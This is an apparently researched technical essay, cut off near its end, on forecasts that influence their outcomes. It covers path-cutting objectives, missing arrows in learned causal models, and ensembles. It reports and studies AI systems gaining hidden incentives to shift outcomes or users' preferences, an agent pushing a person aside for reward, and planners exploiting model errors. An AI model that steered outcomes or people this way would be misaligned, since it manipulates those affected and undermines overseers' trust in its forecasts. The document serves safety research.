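# Missing causal paths and wrong parameters in world models used for forecasts that influence their outcomes

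## Forecasts that change their outcomes, and objectives that cut the influence

A forecast is performative when publishing it changes the outcome it is about. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) gives two examples. One is a self-fulfilling forecast, in which a video platform predicts that a visitor will like a clip and therefore displays it prominently, which makes the visitor more likely to watch it. The other is self-defeating, because a navigation service predicts light traffic on a road and drivers switch to that road until the traffic is no longer light. Some forecasts are meant to change the outcome. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) describes school districts that predict each pupil's chance of graduating so that they can spend extra help on pupils with low scores. If the help works, those low scores turn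 out to be wrong.

The economist Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that any economic forecast with enough authority and reach would invalidate itself. The sociologist Robert Merton coined the phrase "self-fulfilling prophecy" in 1948. The handbook chapter *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies* (2009) recounts his illustration, an invented bank run in which depositors hear that others are about to withdraw and hurry to withdraw first. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2022) notes that, in the worst case, such a rumour alone can bring a bank down.

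The problem also arises in AI safety, where one proposal for safe AI is an "oracle", a system that answers questions and pursues no goals of its own. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), which proposes a system of this kind, describes a case in which several different forecasts might each come true if published. Even a purely predictive system's forecast would then in effect determine which future happens. One remedy is to ask the system for the forecast that would be right if publishing it had no influence. Defining that forecast precisely requires a causal model.

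### Causal models and interventions

*Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) follows the computer scientist Judea Pearl in defining a structural causal model by three parts. The first is a causal graph, a diagram without loops whose arrows show which variables directly affect which others. The second is a set of functions called mechanisms, one for each variable. Each mechanism computes its variable's value from the variable's parents (the variables with arrows into it) and a noise term specific to that variable. The third is a probability distribution over the noise terms, which represent everything the model leaves out. Sampling the noise terms and then applying the mechanisms in order, parents first, gives every variable a value.

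Take a bank. Let X be an index of the bank's weakness, F a published forecast of withdrawals, and Y the withdrawals that then occur. All three are in standardised units, so that 0 means average and 1 means one standard deviation above average. The mechanism for withdrawals is

Y = 0.6X + 0.3F + noise.

Weak banks lose deposits, and so do banks that a forecaster has publicly expected to lose deposits. The numbers 0.6 and 0.3 are mechanism parameters: they fix how strongly each arrow acts. The forecaster looks at X before publishing, so the graph has arrows X → F, X → Y and F → Y. The last of these is the influence path, a chain of arrows from a published forecast to the outcome it forecasts. (Here the chain is a single arrow. In life it would run through newspapers, depositors and queues on the pavement.)

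An intervention, written do(F = f), replaces the mechanism that normally produces F with the constant f and leaves every other mechanism unchanged. This differs from observing that F equals f. Suppose the forecaster has always published 0.6X. On days when F was 0.6, X must have been 1, so withdrawals averaged 0.6 + 0.18 = 0.78. If we instead set F to 0.6 on randomly chosen days, X averages 0 on those days and withdrawals average 0.18. The difference of 0.6 is due to the bank's weakness, which the published forecast reflected.

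A machine-learning system fits a learned world model to data, then uses it to predict what follows an action or, as in *Counterfactual World Models* (2026), what would have followed a different one. Many such models are neural networks with no explicit graph. Others are designed to represent causal structure directly. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) want a predictor that averages its answers over many possible causal models, weighting each by its probability given the data. They also require it to answer questions of the form "what happens under do(published forecast = q)?".

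### Right, wrong and missing answers

For a fixed state of the world, a function R maps each possible forecast to the outcome it would bring about. For a bank with X = 1, the average withdrawals after a forecast f are R(f) = 0.6 + 0.3f. A published forecast comes true on average if it is a fixed point of R, meaning that R(f) = f. Here the fixed point is f = 0.6/0.7, or about 0.857. If the bank's published forecast is 0.6 instead, withdrawals average 0.78.

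Self-defeating forecasts can have fixed points too. If the 0.3 becomes −0.3, because an alarming forecast prompts the bank's owners to put in money and calm the depositors, the forecast 0.6/1.3, about 0.46, comes true on average. In 1954 Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, proved that Morgenstern was too pessimistic about this kind of case. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner give the one-dimensional argument as a drawing exercise. In a square with forecasts from 0 to 1 along the bottom and outcomes from 0 to 1 up the side, any unbroken curve from the left edge to the right edge must touch the diagonal, where forecast and outcome are equal.

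The proof requires the curve to have no break. Suppose a central bank rescues any bank whose published probability of a run is 0.5 or more, and that a run happens with probability 0.1 after a rescue and 0.8 without one. Any forecast below 0.5 is then too low and any forecast of 0.5 or more is too high, so no single number is correct. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) shows that a forecaster can still be calibrated by randomising, meaning that its stated probabilities match the observed frequencies. Here it would publish a number just under 0.5 four times in seven and a number just over 0.5 the rest of the time, and runs would occur half the time, as forecast. Perdomo acknowledges that a perfectly calibrated forecast of this sort can be uninformative, explaining none of the variance in outcomes.

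There can also be too many fixed points. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, imagine a newspaper's AI that publishes a probability p of a bank run. Readers react, and the run then happens with probability

p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9).

The subtracted term is zero at 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9, so each of these forecasts is correct once published. The 0.6 forecast is unstable because publishing a slightly different number moves the probability even further from 0.6. Publishing 0.7 makes the probability 0.718, and publishing 0.5 makes it 0.476.

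The number the AI publishes depends on how its designers score it. A proper scoring rule is a formula that makes honest reporting the best strategy, provided the report cannot affect the event. One standard choice, the quadratic rule, takes twice the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened and subtracts the sum of the squares of all the probabilities in the forecast. Under this rule, publishing 0.1 or 0.9 scores 0.82 on average. Publishing 1, which announces a certain bank run, raises the true probability of a run to 0.946 and scores 0.892 on average, more than any other forecast. The highest-scoring forecast is therefore inaccurate, and this problem is not peculiar to the chosen curve. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that, under fairly mild conditions, a best-scoring forecast strictly between 0 and 1 is almost never a fixed point.

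In the linear bank, by contrast, the noise has the same spread whatever F is, so a forecaster scored on squared error gains nothing from extreme announcements. The forecaster's best forecast is the fixed point, 0.857, but its score still depends on how depositors react to the forecast.

### Living with the influence or cutting it

Bengio and colleagues keep the forecast's influence on its outcome. They ask that a released forecast be one the predictor would still give after accounting for the effect of releasing it, and they allow that "several such fixed points may exist, or none at all". Separate software then picks what to release, using explicit and audited criteria. Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, also accepts the influence but aims to remove the need to pick. His oracle reports a set of values determined by a rule fixed in advance. For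 simple questions about probabilities, and under a mild monotonicity condition, the set is the interval from the no-information baseline to the self-fulfilling equilibrium that a questioner would reach by asking repeatedly. For the bank with X = 1, if a forecast of 0 counts as no information, the interval would be from 0.6 to 0.857.

The other option is to cut the influence path. A path-cutting objective scores a forecast as if the chosen influence paths carried a default value, called the default forecast, instead of the forecast actually made. In the bank example, if the default forecast is F = 0, average withdrawals are 0.6X, which is the path-cut target. Each X has exactly one target, and it does not depend on the published forecast, so the forecaster gains nothing by influencing depositors.

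Heitzig objects that someone who asks a question and reads the answer is not in a world where the answer had no effect, so an influence-free answer describes the wrong world. This is correct as a point about accuracy. With X = 1, the path-cut forecaster publishes 0.6, withdrawals average 0.78, and a branch manager who stocked banknotes for 0.6 runs short. In general, the shortfall is 0.3 times the published forecast. Cutting the path makes the forecast inaccurate but leaves the forecaster with no stake in the reaction. The inaccuracy is greatest where depositors react most strongly, which is also where this protection is most useful.

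(The default is itself a choice with consequences. In standardised units F = 0 is a forecast of average withdrawals. It is not silence, and a forecaster that suddenly went silent might frighten depositors more than a bad number would.)

### Effects along chosen paths

The mathematics of cutting a causal influence comes from *Direct and Indirect Effects* (Pearl, 2013), a paper that dates from 2001. The paper starts from a problem that holding variables fixed can't solve. A drug treats a disease but also causes headaches. Patients with headaches take aspirin, which has its own effect on the disease. The manufacturer wants to know how well the drug would work if it no longer caused headaches. Setting everyone's headaches to zero in the model gives the wrong answer, because people also get headaches for other reasons. The model should instead switch off only the arrow from drug to headache and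 leave headaches otherwise as they are.

Pearl defines the path-specific effect for this purpose. The modeller chooses a reference value x* for the cause X and decides which arrows stay live. In the altered model, each variable uses the current values of the parents whose arrows to it are live. For its other parents, it uses the values they would have had if X had been x*. The path-specific effect is the outcome in this altered model with X set to its new value x, minus the outcome under x*.

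For example, let Z = 2X, W = Z + 5X and Y = Z + 3W, ignoring noise. Moving X from 0 to 1 has a total effect of 23 on Y. To isolate the effect along X → Z → W → Y, we compute W from the new Z (2) and the old X (0), which gives W = 2. We then compute Y from the new W and the old Z (0), which gives Y = 0 + 3 × 2 = 6. The path therefore contributes 6 of the 23. This is the product of the coefficients along the path, as it always is in a linear model. The calculation is odd because it sets Z to 2 when computing W but to 0 when computing Y, which no experimenter could do. Whether any kind of data can identify such effects is a separate problem.

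### The path-specific objective

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, use this effect as a training objective for an agent. They want to protect what they call delicate state, meaning parts of the world, such as a person's political beliefs, that deliberate action can easily harm and for which designers cannot easily write a good reward. They remove the agent's incentive to influence those beliefs rather than trying to write a better reward for them. Their method has four steps, which apply to the bank as follows.

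1. Choose the edge subgraph, that is, the arrows that stay live. Drop the arrows by which the action reaches the delicate variables. For the bank, drop F → Y, but keep the arrow from F to the score, since the score has to depend on the forecast somehow.
2. Set a default action, and assume some policy for any later actions. For the bank, the default is F = 0.
3. Impute the delicate variables, which means computing the values they would have taken under the default action. For the bank, Y = 0.6X + noise.
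4. Score the action actually under consideration, with the delicate variables held at those imputed values. For the bank, the score is the squared gap between f and 0.6X + noise, and on average it is smallest at f = 0.6X.

An ordinary objective scores action a using the values that the delicate variables would take under a, while the path-specific objective uses the values they would have taken under the default. No chain of arrows leads from the action to the delicate variables in the live graph, so an agent that is optimal for this objective cannot raise its score by steering them, though it may still affect them by accident.

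Their smallest experiment shows both points. An agent wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long route gets it there late, but a person is standing on the short route, next to a river. The agent can push the person into the water. The person's position is the delicate state.

| Action | Person on the path | Person in the river |
|---|---|---|
| Take the long way | reward 1, episode ends | reward 1, episode ends |
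| Take the short way | nothing happens | reward 10, episode ends |
| Barge | person goes into the river, reward 0 | (no further use) |

A standard agent barges, takes the short way and collects 10. For the path-specific agent, Farquhar and colleagues impute "person on the path" at every step. Barging then gains nothing, because in the imputed world the person still blocks the short way afterwards. The agent therefore takes the long way and collects 1. The low return is intended, since the reward never included everything the designers cared about. When Farquhar and colleagues add a penalty of 11 for barging, to check the result against what the designers wanted, the standard agent's total is −1 and the path-specific agent's is still 1.

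Farquhar and colleagues then give the agent a one-in-ten chance of acting randomly at each step. It now sometimes knocks the person into the river by accident, after which it takes the short way and collects the reward of 10. Its average return rises to 1.43, or 0.9 with the penalty counted. They regard this behavior as mostly desirable because the agent responds to the world as it finds it. In the bank example, the equivalent would be a forecaster that reports a weak bank as weak, whatever weakened it, but has no reason to start a run.

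### Where the default values come from

Most of the work in the third step is producing the imputed values. Farquhar and colleagues offer three ways to do this. The most principled is a policy baseline, in which the designers choose a default policy they trust, simulate the world under it, and record how the delicate state would have evolved. This needs a simulator good enough to run the counterfactual. Without one, they can use a state baseline, a rule for how the delicate state tends to drift by itself, given its current value and surroundings, with no policy in the calculation. The crudest way is to freeze the delicate state at its present value, which is reasonable if the designers can record that value and expect it to change little. Whichever they use, the imputed value must not depend, even indirectly, on the action they are scoring, or the incentive returns.

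These choices give different results for the bank. A policy baseline would simulate withdrawals in a month when the forecaster publishes 0 regardless, which yields 0.6X. Freezing withdrawals at today's level would remove the influence, but it would also leave nothing to forecast. Freezing is better suited to variables upstream of the outcome, such as depositors' present confidence in the bank, than to the outcome itself.

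A second experiment simulated a news recommender whose users grow fonder of whatever topics it shows them. The three methods performed about equally. Each slowed the drift in users' preferences compared with ordinary training, the policy baseline marginally the most, without meaningful loss of accuracy and with less than 15% added training time. None of them stopped the drift. Even a recommender that chose topics at random caused some, because in this simulation seeing a topic changes users' preferences whether or not the recommender has an incentive to change them. Farquhar and colleagues therefore say that the approach gives safety only where the delicate state is "stable", meaning that influence without an incentive behind it is unlikely to do harm. They say that stability looks hard to prove. Bank deposits may not meet this condition, since a careless rumour can cause a bank run.

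They say that to compute the objective, a designer must first define the causal graph and choose its variables, which they call difficult in real settings, where "it is unclear how to carve up reality". They wrote the rules of the barging world themselves, so they knew which arrow ran from the agent's action to the person's position. Nobody has written down such rules for how a bank's depositors behave. A designer who lacks the graph can try to take it from a learned world model, but the objective can then cut only the arrows in that model.

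## How a missing path differs from a wrong parameter

A learned model of the bank can be wrong about the forecast's influence by giving the arrow F → Y the wrong strength, which is a parametric error, or by lacking the arrow, which is a structural error. The true mechanism for withdrawals is still Y = 0.6X + 0.3F + noise and the default forecast is still F = 0, so the correct path-cut forecast is 0.6X.

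### The arrow is present but its strength is wrong

Suppose the system fits Y = aX + bF + noise to records from months in which the forecaster published 0.6X plus a small random amount, perhaps from rounding or late revisions. Because F is nearly proportional to X in these records, the system can estimate the sum a + 0.6b, which is 0.78, much more precisely than it can estimate a or b separately. If it estimates b as 0.2 instead of 0.3, it will estimate a as about 0.66 instead of 0.6. The path-cut forecast is then 0.66X, which is 10% too high.

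The cut still removes the incentive to influence depositors, however bad the estimate is. The system scores a forecast f by its squared distance from 0.66X + noise, which does not depend on f. A system that put b at 2 would put a at −0.42 and predict that weak banks gain deposits, but frightening depositors would still not improve a forecast's score under this rule.

More records shrink the error, provided that F varies separately from X. If F followed X exactly, no number of records would separate a from b. The standard error of b is the standard deviation of the noise, divided by the standard deviation of the random part of the forecast and by the square root of the number of records. With standard deviations of 0.6 and 0.1, respectively, 10,000 records give a standard error of 0.06 and a million give 0.006. The error in a is roughly 0.6 times as large. The default value of F determines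 whether an error in b affects the target. With F = 0, b drops out of the target, but with a default of 1 the target would be aX + b, and any error in b would enter it directly.

More data can correct a wrong parameter, but not a wrong functional form. In *Plug-in Performative Optimization*, Lin and Zrnic (2023) give the example of a coin whose chance of heads is 0.5 + μθ + ηθ² when the published forecast is θ. The fitted model allows only 0.5 + βθ. If the forecaster tries values of θ spread evenly between 0 and 1, β approaches μ + 0.75η as the data grow. With μ and η both 0.2, β is 0.35, so the model puts the chance of heads after a forecast of 1 at 0.85 when it is really 0.9. More coin flips won't close that gap. Lin and Zrnic show that the extra loss from optimising inside a fitted model is at most twice the sum of a statistical error and a misspecification error. For a broad class of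 problems, the statistical error shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the square root of the sample size, but more data does not reduce the misspecification error. *Unified Inference Framework for Single and Multi-Player Performative Prediction* (2026) extends this result to the chosen forecast. Under certain conditions, the degree of misspecification limits how far that forecast can be from the true optimum, and the distance is zero if the model family contains the true response.

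Both results are for a forecaster that tries to do well on the outcomes it causes, so they bound its losses but don't cover its incentives. In the coin example, the path-cutting objective returns the right answer despite the wrong curve, because the model and the truth both give 0.5 at the default θ = 0. If the model lacks the arrow, it has one constant chance of heads, which is 0.667 when fitted to the same flips. This model has no path to cut, so it still returns 0.667 instead of 0.5.

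### The arrow is missing

Let the bank's model be Y = cX + noise, with no arrow from F. The system first fits it to records from before anyone published forecasts. F was 0 in all of them, so c comes out at 0.6 and the forecast is correct despite the missing arrow.

The forecaster now publishes 0.6X, depositors react, and withdrawals average 0.6X + 0.3(0.6X) = 0.78X. If the system refits on these new records, c becomes 0.78 because the coefficient on X absorbs the influence of the forecast. Statisticians call this omitted-variable bias. In a linear model, its size is the effect of the omitted variable on the outcome (0.3) times the slope of the omitted variable on the included one (0.6), which is 0.18. *On the Role of the Zero Conditional Mean Assumption for Causal Inference* (2022) points out that a regression coefficient has a causal interpretation only when this product is zero. The same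 paper shows that the regression's errors can average zero at every value of the included variable even when the bias is present, as they do here. Withdrawals scatter evenly around 0.78X, so a plot of the residuals shows no sign of the bias.

The designer then applies the path-cutting objective. It switches off every arrow from F to Y, of which the model has none, and returns 0.78X. The forecaster publishes that, withdrawals average 0.6X + 0.3(0.78X) = 0.834X, and the next refit gives 0.834. In general,

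next slope = 0.6 + 0.3 × current slope.

If a refit leaves the slope c unchanged, then c = 0.6 + 0.3c, so c = 0.6/(1 − 0.3), or about 0.857. Subtracting c = 0.6 + 0.3c from the equation above shows that each refit multiplies the slope's distance from 0.857 by 0.3, so the slope converges to this self-fulfilling fixed point. The distance starts at 0.257 and falls to 0.077, then 0.023.

| Refits so far | Arrow missing: published slope | Arrow missing: slope of withdrawals | Arrow present, strengths right: published slope | Arrow present, strengths right: slope of withdrawals |
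|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.6 | 0.78 | 0.6 | 0.78 |
| 1 | 0.78 | 0.834 | 0.6 | 0.78 |
| 2 | 0.834 | 0.850 | 0.6 | 0.78 |
| 3 | 0.850 | 0.855 | 0.6 | 0.78 |
| Limit | 0.857 | 0.857 | 0.6 | 0.78 |

If forecasts were self-defeating, with an influence of −0.3 instead of 0.3, the slope would go 0.6, 0.42, 0.474, 0.458 and settle near 0.46. With an influence of 1 or more, it would grow without limit. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner present the general theorem that repeated retraining converges to a unique stable point if the loss function is sufficiently curved and smooth and the data respond weakly enough to the deployed model. Each round multiplies the distance to that point by at most a fixed factor below 1, which is 0.3 for the bank.

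In the table, the system with the right graph is wrong by 0.18X every month indefinitely, while the error of the system with the missing arrow shrinks from 0.18X to 0.054X to 0.016X and eventually to zero. A supervisor who compared their forecasts with outcomes would therefore wrongly keep the system with the missing arrow. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable points to echo chambers, because the data that arise there give no reason to change the model.

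Retraining gives some evidence of the missing path before the forecasts settle. *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang, 2022) analyses a model of the same form as the bank's, a function of X plus a constant times the forecast. A learner given only X and Y does worse when the deployed forecaster is replaced, because the relation between X and Y has changed. For squared error, the paper's bounds make the extra loss equal to the squared strength of the influence times the average squared difference between the old and new forecasts. When the forecast changes from 0.6X to 0.78X, with X in standardised units, the extra loss is 0.3² × 0.18², or about 0.003, which matches the squared gap between 0.78 and 0.834. A system that kept its old records could therefore detect the slope drifting upwards. But depositors who had grown more nervous for an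 unrelated reason would produce the same drift, and each step is less than a third of the one before. Once successive forecasters agree, the extra loss is zero, even though the forecast still influences the outcome just as strongly.

### Where the omitted influence goes

The damage from an omission depends on what happens to the influence that the model leaves out.

In the retraining example, another arrow in the model comes to include the effect of the missing path, which defeats the objective. No version of the forecaster is trained to influence depositors, but each is trained to predict a target that already includes their reaction to the previous version. Repeated retraining therefore ends at the forecast that cutting the path was meant to rule out.

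Absorption is worse when the absorbing variable is something the system controls. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) built a game in which an agent plays a prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move. Defecting always scores half a point more in the present round, but an agent that always cooperates scores 0 a round and one that always defects scores −0.5. They trained the agent to value only the present round, so it should have defected. But the agent could not see its previous move, and it tended to repeat that move, apart from one random move in ten. Its estimate of the value of cooperating therefore included the benefit of having cooperated the round before. In three of five runs with a standard method called Q-learning, the agent kept cooperating 80–90% of the time. It had acquired an incentive to influence its own future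 circumstances even though its model did not include them.

A model can leave out a mediator, a variable partway along the path of an influence, without causing a problem. The standard rule for deleting a mediator from a causal graph is to draw an arrow directly from its cause to its effect. In the bank example, F → Y already stands in for newspapers, depositors and queues, so cutting it removes the influence that runs through all of them. A problem arises when designers instead cut the path at a mediator they know about. Suppose 0.2 of the influence runs through newspaper coverage and 0.1 through other banks, which read the forecast and call in their loans, and the designers cut only the arrow into newspaper coverage. If the model has a direct arrow F → Y for the remaining 0.1 and they leave it live, the system compares f with 0.6X + 0.1f, and the best forecast is 0.6X/0.9, about 0.667X.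 The forecaster's score then still depends on how the other banks react. If the model has no such arrow, the coefficient on X absorbs the 0.1, and repeated refitting leads to the same forecast. In both cases the objective partly fails, to the extent of the influence that bypasses the cut.

Wrong default values can do similar damage without any structural error. A default that is merely inaccurate biases the target, as a wrong parameter does, and leaves the forecaster with no stake in the reaction. By contrast, a default that follows the forecaster's own output lets past forecasts influence the target. Suppose the designers have the right graph and strengths but choose a seemingly neutral default, whatever the previous version of the system would have published. The target is then 0.6X plus 0.3 times the previous forecast, which is the retraining equation again, and the slope climbs from 0.6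 to 0.78 to 0.834 as before. This default obeys the rule of Farquhar and colleagues against any dependence on the current action, but the forecaster's influence returns across rounds.

Finally, the model may omit the influence entirely, with no arrow for it and no other coefficient that has absorbed it. The bank's first model is an example, since it was fitted to records from before any forecasts and never refitted. Its published forecast stays at 0.6X indefinitely, the same forecast that the path-cutting objective would produce. A planner that searches this model for profitable actions finds none that work through depositors, so it has no reason to exploit the path. The path still exists in the world, however, and the forecast still adds 0.18X to withdrawals, a side effect that the model cannot predict.

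The incentive can also return from outside the model if someone selects among systems by their real results. Suppose the bank's managers run twenty copies of the forecaster with slightly different slopes, each covering its own branches, and every month replace the least accurate copies with duplicates of the most accurate. When a copy with slope c publishes the forecast cX, withdrawals are (0.6 + 0.3c)X, so the error is (0.6 − 0.7c)X, which is zero when c is about 0.857. Selection moves the population towards this self-fulfilling forecast, although no copy contains an arrow from F to Y.

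Krueger and colleagues tested this kind of selection. In one task, a learner had to predict two random quantities that both averaged zero, so the intended answer was zero for each. If it predicted more than 0.5 for one of them, the other lost all its variance in the next round and became trivial to predict. Learners trained by ordinary gradient descent, which adjusts a model in small steps to reduce its current error, almost never did this. The researchers then added population-based training, in which many learners run in parallel and copies of the best fifth periodically replace the worst fifth. With large populations, learners often gave less accurate predictions for one quantity, which made the other easier to predict. In the simulated news recommender that Farquhar and colleagues later reused, population-based training raised accuracy sooner and also changed users' interests faster and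 further. That extra drift appeared only in recommenders with more than 60% accuracy, so a test on less accurate ones would have missed it.

As a remedy, they rotated the learners among copies of the environment so that a learner would not benefit from its own influence. This worked well in the two small tasks but failed in the recommender. Farquhar and colleagues attribute the failure to a problem with defaults. Rotation in effect scores a learner in a world that its current action did not shape, but the learners return to the same few worlds after a fixed number of steps, and those worlds drift apart in the meantime.

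The predictor design of Bengio and colleagues forbids any training signal, and any choice among saved versions of the model, that depends on what happened after deployment. This would stop the bank's managers from selecting forecasters by their results after deployment. The retraining sequence could still occur, because the design lets later observations enter the dataset for the next training run, and that is enough if the fitted model lacks the arrow. To guard against this, Bengio and colleagues require the predictor to treat its own published forecasts as interventions with possible effects, and they assume that some correct causal model is among the candidates.

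### How one extra arrow breaks a guarantee

Other remedies for influential forecasts also work only if particular arrows are absent. One is to condition the forecast on whatever it influences the outcome through. In the earlier central bank example, the rescue policy made any single probability of a run wrong once it was published. The pair "0.8 if there is no rescue, 0.1 if there is" is correct whatever the bank does.

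Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025), in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, work out when this is bound to succeed. Their condition is d-separation, a property that anyone can check on the graph without knowing any of the numbers. A path between two variables is any unbroken sequence of arrows joining them, whichever way the arrows point. A collider on a path is a variable with both neighbouring arrows of the path pointing into it. A set of variables A blocks a path in either of two situations:

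- the path passes through a member of A that is not a collider on it;
- the path contains a collider that is outside A and has no descendant in A.

A d-separates two variables if it blocks every path between them.

Let F now be the published conditional forecast, A the rescue decision and Y the run. They prove that a correct conditional forecast of Y given A exists in every model compatible with the graph if and only if A d-separates F from Y. This is also exactly when the distribution of Y given A never depends on the forecast. The result holds even if the forecast only has to be right for the values of A that actually occur. When the forecast depends on observed features, such as the bank's weakness X, A and X together must d-separate F from Y.

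In the graph F → A → Y, the only path from forecast to run passes through A. Since A is not a collider, conditioning on it blocks the path and the guarantee holds. If shareholders also read the forecast, the graph needs a second arrow, F → Y. This path has no variable between F and Y, so conditioning can't block it. Suppose that when the forecast for the no-rescue case is 0.5 or more, alarmed shareholders put in money and the true probability of a run in that case drops from 0.8 to 0.3. Suppose also that the central bank now sometimes rescues and sometimes doesn't, whatever the forecast. Any forecast below 0.5 for the no-rescue case is then too low, and any forecast of 0.5 or more is too high. No forecast for that case can be correct, which is the problem conditioning on A was supposed to solve.

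The proof by Boeken and colleagues uses the same trick on any unblocked path. They define the influence along the path so that the outcome follows one distribution unless that distribution is forecast, in which case the outcome follows another. This is a worst case. A particular model with the extra arrow may still have a correct forecast, as the linear bank model does at 0.857X, but the graph alone no longer guarantees that one exists.

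A missing variable can have the same effect as a missing arrow. Suppose that the central bank's decision also depends on private information about the bank's loans, and that this information leaks to large depositors. A is then a collider on the path F → A ← private information → Y, and conditioning on A opens that path. A rescue that follows a mild forecast suggests that the private information was bad, so the chance of a run given a rescue varies with the forecast. Boeken and colleagues assume that A and Y have no hidden common causes.

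The same condition governs retraining. When A does separate forecast from outcome, every value of A can occur after any forecast, and the forecasting model can express the truth, Boeken and colleagues show that a single refit gives the correct conditional forecast and later refits leave it alone. With the extra arrow each refit learns the response to the previous forecast, as in the bank. (How to pay a forecaster so that it reports the correct conditional forecast is a separate problem.)

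### Is a missing arrow only a parameter set to zero?

A statistician might object that this distinction is artificial, because the model without F → Y is the model with b = 0, so the missing arrow is an error of 0.3 in the parameter b.

If a model includes the path from forecast to outcome, wrongly estimating the path's strength as zero is an ordinary parameter error. Lin and Zrnic describe a family of models for self-fulfilling forecasts in which the distribution of outcomes is a mixture of the old distribution and the forecast itself, weighted by a number β between 0 and 1. At β = 0 forecasts have no influence, and at β = 1 they always come true. A system that wrongly estimates β at 0 still has the path in its model, so new data can change the estimate and the path can still be cut.

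The objection fails once someone has excluded the arrow from the forecast to withdrawals. The model is then Y = cX, which gives the same withdrawals for every forecast, whatever c is. For a bank with weakness X = 1, the true average is 0.6 + 0.3f, where f is the forecast. Setting c to 0.78 matches this average only when f = 0.6, and any other value of c also matches it for at most one forecast. The fitted c measures a mixture of the bank's weakness and the forecaster's past behaviour, so it changes whenever that behaviour does. It is not even a poor estimate of the forecast's influence. The models in an ensemble can therefore have nearly the same c and still be wrong about what a different forecast would do.

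In Bayesian terms, the exclusion gives b ≠ 0 a prior probability of zero, which stays zero when multiplied by any likelihood. Data can still overcome a strongly sceptical prior. Suppose the system keeps the arrow but starts with a prior for b centred on 0 with a standard deviation of 0.01. If the data alone would give an estimate of 0.3, the 10,000 records described earlier move the system's estimate only to about 0.008, but a million records move it to 0.22, and more records bring it closer to 0.3. Bengio and colleagues accordingly require a positive prior probability for every causal model among their candidates, though this does not help with a model that is not among them.

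Even in a model that includes every arrow between the recorded variables, a missing path can't always be treated as a coefficient wrongly set to zero. An unrecorded variable has no coefficient in the model. If it is a common cause of two recorded variables, omitting it makes their noise terms correlated, and a model with independent noise has no parameter for that correlation. Reversed arrows are also a problem, because a graph without loops can't contain both X → Y and Y → X.

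The practical advice is therefore to leave arrows in when in doubt. *Misspecification and Unreliable Interpretations in Psychology and Social Science* (2020) argues that ruling out an effect is a stronger assumption than allowing one, so a researcher who is unsure of the structure should enlarge the model. *Causality and Statistical Learning* (2010) goes further and holds that anything that could plausibly have an effect will not have an effect of exactly zero. On that view, if a depositor can read the forecast, that is reason enough to draw F → Y.

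But the same paper notes that graphical models of this kind cannot be identified without some structural zeroes, meaning effects that the modeller fixes at exactly zero. If everything may affect everything, the data cannot determine how strong each effect is. So a designer has to leave some arrows out, and needs a reason for each omission. Time order can be a good reason. Bengio and colleagues exclude any causal model in which the predictions from a training run affect the data used in that run, which is safe because the data came first. Time order does not justify leaving out the arrow from a published forecast to withdrawals a month later.

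## What ensembles and Bayesian dynamics models measure

If a designer has left out the wrong arrow, the system would ideally report low confidence in its path-cut forecast. The usual way to estimate a learned world model's confidence is to train several models on the same task and measure how much their predictions differ. Such an ensemble is fairly good at revealing parametric errors caused by too little data. But if every model lacks the same arrow, their predictions can be nearly identical and still wrong.

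### How a probabilistic ensemble works

The standard design comes from PETS, a method introduced in *Deep Reinforcement Learning in a Handful of Trials using Probabilistic Dynamics Models* (Chua, Calandra and colleagues, 2018). PETS trains a probabilistic ensemble to predict the next state of a robot or other system from its current state and an action. It then uses these predictions to search for actions that earn a high reward.

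1. Bootstrap the data. From N recorded transitions, draw N at random with replacement, so that some records appear several times and others not at all. Repeat this for each member. PETS has five.
2. Train one neural network on each resampled dataset. The network outputs a mean m and a variance v for the next state. For a single quantity y, training minimises (y − m)²/v + log v. The first term makes an error costly if the network stated a small variance, and the second makes it costly to state a large variance everywhere.
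3. Average the members' predicted variances. This is the estimate of noise, or aleatoric uncertainty, which more data would not remove.
4. Take the variance of the members' means. This is the estimate of epistemic uncertainty, which comes from a lack of data.

Suppose five members predict 0.76, 0.77, 0.78, 0.79 and 0.80, each with a variance of 1. The noise estimate is then 1, and the epistemic estimate is the variance of the five predictions, 0.0002, or a standard deviation of about 0.014. The epistemic estimate uses the members' disagreement because plentiful records push every member towards the same function, while in a gap between records each member extrapolates differently.

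A Bayesian dynamics model starts with a prior distribution over its parameters and updates it on the data to get a posterior. It measures uncertainty by the spread of predictions across parameter values drawn from that posterior, whereas an ensemble uses the disagreement between its members. Chua and colleagues call Bayesian inference the principled way to capture epistemic uncertainty, but they use bootstrapped ensembles because these are simpler and still give reasonable estimates.

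To plan, PETS starts 20 simulated copies of the current state, runs each through the ensemble's members under a candidate sequence of actions, and averages the rewards. It executes only the first action of the best sequence and then plans again. On half-cheetah, a simulated running robot, it needed 8 times less data than one leading method that learns without a model, and 125 times less than another. When Chua and colleagues tested the parts separately, the full design did best on most tasks. Single networks that output a variance came second, ahead of ensembles that output only a mean.

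### Why planners need a penalty

A planner compares many action sequences and picks the one with the highest predicted reward. This favours good plans, but also plans whose reward the model overestimates. Researchers call the second effect model exploitation.

In *Learning Dynamics Models for Model Predictive Agents*, Lutter, Hasenclever and colleagues (2021) found that planners exploited errors in learned models of simulated control tasks. With a learned humanoid model, the planner found actions that kept the body floating in mid-air. In a task to catch a ball in a cup, the ball passed through the top of the cup in the model. Both errors occurred with ensembles. The planner averaged rewards over the ensemble members, so either most members shared the error or a few very optimistic ones outweighed the rest.

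Exploitation is especially harmful when the system learns from a fixed dataset, because it can't test a plan and find out that the plan fails. Two methods from 2020 deal with this by penalising uncertainty.

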